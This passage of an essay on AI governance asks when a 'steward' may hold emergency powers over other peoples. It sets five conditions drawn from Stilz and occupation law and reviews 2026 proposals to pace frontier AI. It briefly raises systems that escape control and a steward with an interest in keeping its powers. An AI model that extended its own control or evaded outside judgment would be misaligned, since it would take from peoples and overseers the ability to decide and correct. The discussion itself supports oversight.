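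But occupation law sets no general deadline for leaving. Chehtman notes that the power to make laws matters more in long occupations, so an army that stays will find more reasons to legislate. Short occupations can also go too far. The American-led authority that ran Iraq in 2003 and 2004 let foreigners own most kinds of Iraqi business outright, which was hardly necessary to keep order.

The law of occupation wouldn't cover a steward in any case. It applies to armies that hold territory, and many lawyers think that control of the air alone is not enough, so control of software presumably isn't either. It also leaves out armed groups that fight inside their own state. Chehtman objects to that omission, arguing that anyone who accepts the criminal courts of a lawful occupying state should also accept those of an unlawful occupant or of an armed group that controls territory. By similar reasoning,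 being a company shouldn't exempt a steward from an occupant's duties. But his argument gives whoever has control powers as well as duties. That is tolerable for murder trials, because someone has to hold them, but control is a poor reason to let a steward make decisions that a council could soon make itself.

### Five conditions

None of these sources sets out a test for stewards. The following one is an inference from Stilz and the law of occupation. A steward may govern a matter without authorization only while all five conditions hold:

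1. The danger is real.
2. No authorized body can meet it in time, even with the steward's help.
3. The steward takes only the powers it needs.
4. Somebody else judges whether the emergency continues.
5. The steps for handing back the powers have dates.

The first condition shouldn't require certainty. Someone who smells gas may break a neighbor's window before anyone measures the gas, but the smell alone doesn't justify taking over the house. The more power a steward takes and the longer it keeps that power, the stronger its evidence should be. Evidence that only the steward has seen becomes less persuasive with each week, because the steward has had time to show it to someone else.

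A legislature that is slow may still be able to act, so slowness alone doesn't meet the second condition. Britain's Parliament passed its Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. A steward that sees a danger coming should warn the legislature and lend it experts rather than act in its place. The steward's emergency authority over the clinics ends at nine if the council can take over the decision then.

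Under the third condition, adapted from Article 43, the steward should have to show that it can't stop the worm while leaving the existing rule in place. It may need to disconnect the clinics, but it probably doesn't need to read patients' records to find out who opened the infected file if network logs would show that. Usefulness is too weak a standard because nearly any extra power would be useful in a crisis. Keeping existing rules where possible also preserves something to hand back, as the Belgian courts did.

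The fourth condition, that someone other than the steward must judge whether the emergency continues, follows from Stilz's view that a colonizer shouldn't judge its own subjects' readiness to govern themselves. A steward that earns money from control has an interest in the emergency continuing. An honest steward may also misjudge, since people who look at cyberattacks all day can come to think everything is urgent. The judge could be a panel on which each people chooses one member and the rest come from elsewhere. It would need access to the steward's evidence and the power to end its measures. Bosnia's High Representative is not subject to a judge of this kind.

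An end date matters because it makes the steward show that the emergency continues, instead of leaving C to show that it is over. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60 percent. A steward could similarly act alone for three days, then need the panel's approval to continue for 21 days, and then for three months at a time, with more votes required for each extension. The exact numbers matter less than the rising majority, because the longer a danger lasts, the more time the peoples have had to decide about it themselves.

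The handover could follow Stilz's stages. After one month, the council would regain control of the clinics that the worm never reached. After three months, it would control all of them, although the steward could cut off an infected clinic for a day if the worm came back. After six months, C's own technicians would have that power too.

### Would the limits leave the danger unmet?

A defender of the steward will say that an emergency may outlast the steward's powers. The panel might deadlock, or the council might refuse to disconnect a clinic that is infecting hospitals in A. If the steward's powers still lapsed on schedule, people could die as a result.

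The conditions allow most of this. The steward can act first and explain afterward, and it can get an extension whenever its evidence supports one. If C's refusal endangers people in A, Stilz's exception applies, and the panel may let the steward keep that one power despite C's objection. Deadlock is harder to handle, because if every power continued until the panel agreed to end it, the steward would gain by obstructing the panel, and if every power lapsed, a single stubborn member could let the worm spread. A reasonable compromise would keep the power to contain the worm for one more fixed term and let everything else lapse.

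The panel will eventually end a measure too early, and people will suffer whom an unrestrained steward would have saved. But an unrestrained steward will also make mistakes, and nobody will be able to stop it. The steward's judgment is probably better than anyone else's in the first hour, but after six months, when the evidence is available, it is much harder to believe that nobody else can judge the situation.

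The defender might also say that the danger is permanent, because AI will always make some attacks easy. Fires are a permanent danger too, and towns deal with them by setting up fire brigades under laws they can change. If the danger will never end, a steward has reason to seek authorization sooner, since otherwise its emergency powers would never end either.

### Who proposed to decide for whom in 2026

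Governments and companies have begun to decide how to respond to dangerous AI, and most of the people affected had no part in those decisions, though no steward in 2026 openly claims emergency powers over foreign peoples.

| Measure or proposal | Who decides | Whom it affects | Who had no part |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order to Anthropic, June | The Commerce Department | Foreign users of two models | Foreign peoples |
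| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nobody yet; the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort | Everyone, if governments ever use the tools | Any people's representatives, since AI company employees signed it |
| Amodei's three steps, September | AI companies in democracies, then governments | Everyone | Peoples without a leading AI company, at least until the third step |
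| White House accord, September | Each company, for its own models | Everyone who relies on those models | Congress and foreign peoples |
| US-China dialogue, September | Two governments | Possibly everyone | The peoples of all other countries |
| Amodei's outline of a law, November | The US Congress | American developers and their users everywhere | Foreign peoples |

The June order comes closest to emergency rule. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. Fortune (2026) reports that the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were unavailable to everyone for several weeks before access returned. A government may control what its companies export, and this order was at least brief, but foreigners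 couldn't examine the danger, and the order treated a foreign nurse the same as a foreign hacker.

Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the July letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Its 1,224 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, want the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development, in case the world needs them. They don't ask for a slowdown now. Their proposal could help with the fourth condition, because judging an emergency requires tools for checking what the developers are doing.

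The signatories disagree about who should use these tools. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with, since their commitment would sway other countries. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wants democratic processes to set the pace, and says the public first needs far more information about how companies train and use their systems. Ball's route is probably faster, but A's legislature would receive a decision that two foreign governments had already made.

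In September Amodei went further and called for developers to slow down. In his first step, companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have, which does not require another people's permission. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones only in the third step. He writes that "society must have a say", but a democracy with no leading AI company has no clear role in setting the limits.

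Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's *Global Times* called his plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The newspaper speaks for a government with its own ambitions in AI, but it is right that China would join after others had set the standards. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why Amodei should have this much influence, given that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

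Signatories of the White House accord write of a future for "the American people and the world", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but the world had no part in writing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no common auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company would pick the outsider who checks its work. The accord therefore fails the fourth condition. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027, which would help to decide how companies report incidents, so these companies would again be choosing who judges them.

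The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people. Their dialogue has produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between them, but it would not have alerted Australia to the agent in its Medicare portal. The two governments haven't agreed on any limits for AI development. If they did, they could reasonably bind their own companies, but they would have no authority over what A may build.

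The main change since October is that Amodei now puts more weight on legislation. His November essay outlines a US law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a way of pacing the leading developers. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. The proposed law does better on the second condition, because Congress is an authorized body for Americans. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws on AI. That would leave California, but not B, able to add its own rules.

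### When the developer helped to cause the danger

Developers who warn of an emergency are often building the technology they warn about. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has taken the first formal step toward a share sale and that xAI has raised $20 billion to expand its AI work. Amodei concedes that a company leading the field also speeds it up.

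Someone who accidentally starts a fire may still put it out, and has a stronger duty to do so than anyone else. But he may not charge the neighbors for it or take over their house. By the same reasoning, a developer that helped cause an emergency may act to contain it, but should bear the costs and give up any commercial gain. It also has more reason than others to want a lenient judge, so it should have no part in choosing who judges it.

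Often the least intrusive response is for the steward to stop its own activity. If its own agents spread the worm, the steward can switch them off without any authority over C. Developers object that their rivals would carry on if they stopped. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company can risk slowing down alone.

Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the companies want. Suppose two companies each score the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Racing while the other slows down scores 4, both slowing down scores 3, both racing scores 2, and slowing down alone scores 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so they both race and get 2, though they would both prefer 3. Now suppose that each company fears losing control of AI so much that it gives a joint slowdown 4 and racing alone 3. Then each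 will slow down if it is sure the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

If the companies are in an assurance game, embedded evaluators might be enough, because they can tell each company whether its rivals have slowed down. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each has a reason to cheat, and somebody has to punish cheating, which is a job for public authorities. A company doesn't need control over another people's clinics, power cuts or medical records in either game.

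### Acts that nobody can undo

Deferring a claim makes sense only if what is claimed can still be returned later. If the steward stops the worm by erasing every patient record in C, no later handover can bring the records back. The loss can also be gradual. If the steward runs A's grid for ten years under emergency powers, A's control room will close and its engineers will retire. By the time the legislature regains authority over the grid, there may be nobody in A who knows how to run it.

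Irreversible measures need a stricter rule. The steward should choose a reversible measure if one would work nearly as well. Otherwise, the panel should approve the irreversible one beforehand, and the people concerned should consent if there is time to ask them. Without consent, the steward should go ahead only if waiting would do permanent harm clearly worse than the measure's own.

This rule makes it easier to justify slowing AI down than building it faster. Governments can end a slowdown whenever they like, but they might not be able to regain control of a system that has escaped. A company that races to build advanced AI before an authoritarian state does is taking that risk for everyone.

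Slowing down can also lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI would cure diseases sooner, some patients it could have saved will die during a slowdown, and their deaths are irreversible too. Peoples could reasonably differ on how to weigh those deaths against the risk of losing control, which is a reason to ask them.

If Amodei's estimate is right, there may be time to seek authorization. His most urgent forecast allowed six months, and the UN organized East Timor's ballot on independence in less than four, in a territory under military occupation. A worldwide vote on AI would be a far bigger task than East Timor's ballot, but a vote in C would be a smaller one. During those months, C's council would need its own evidence and advisers, because its members couldn't make an informed choice if only the steward knew how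 the system worked.
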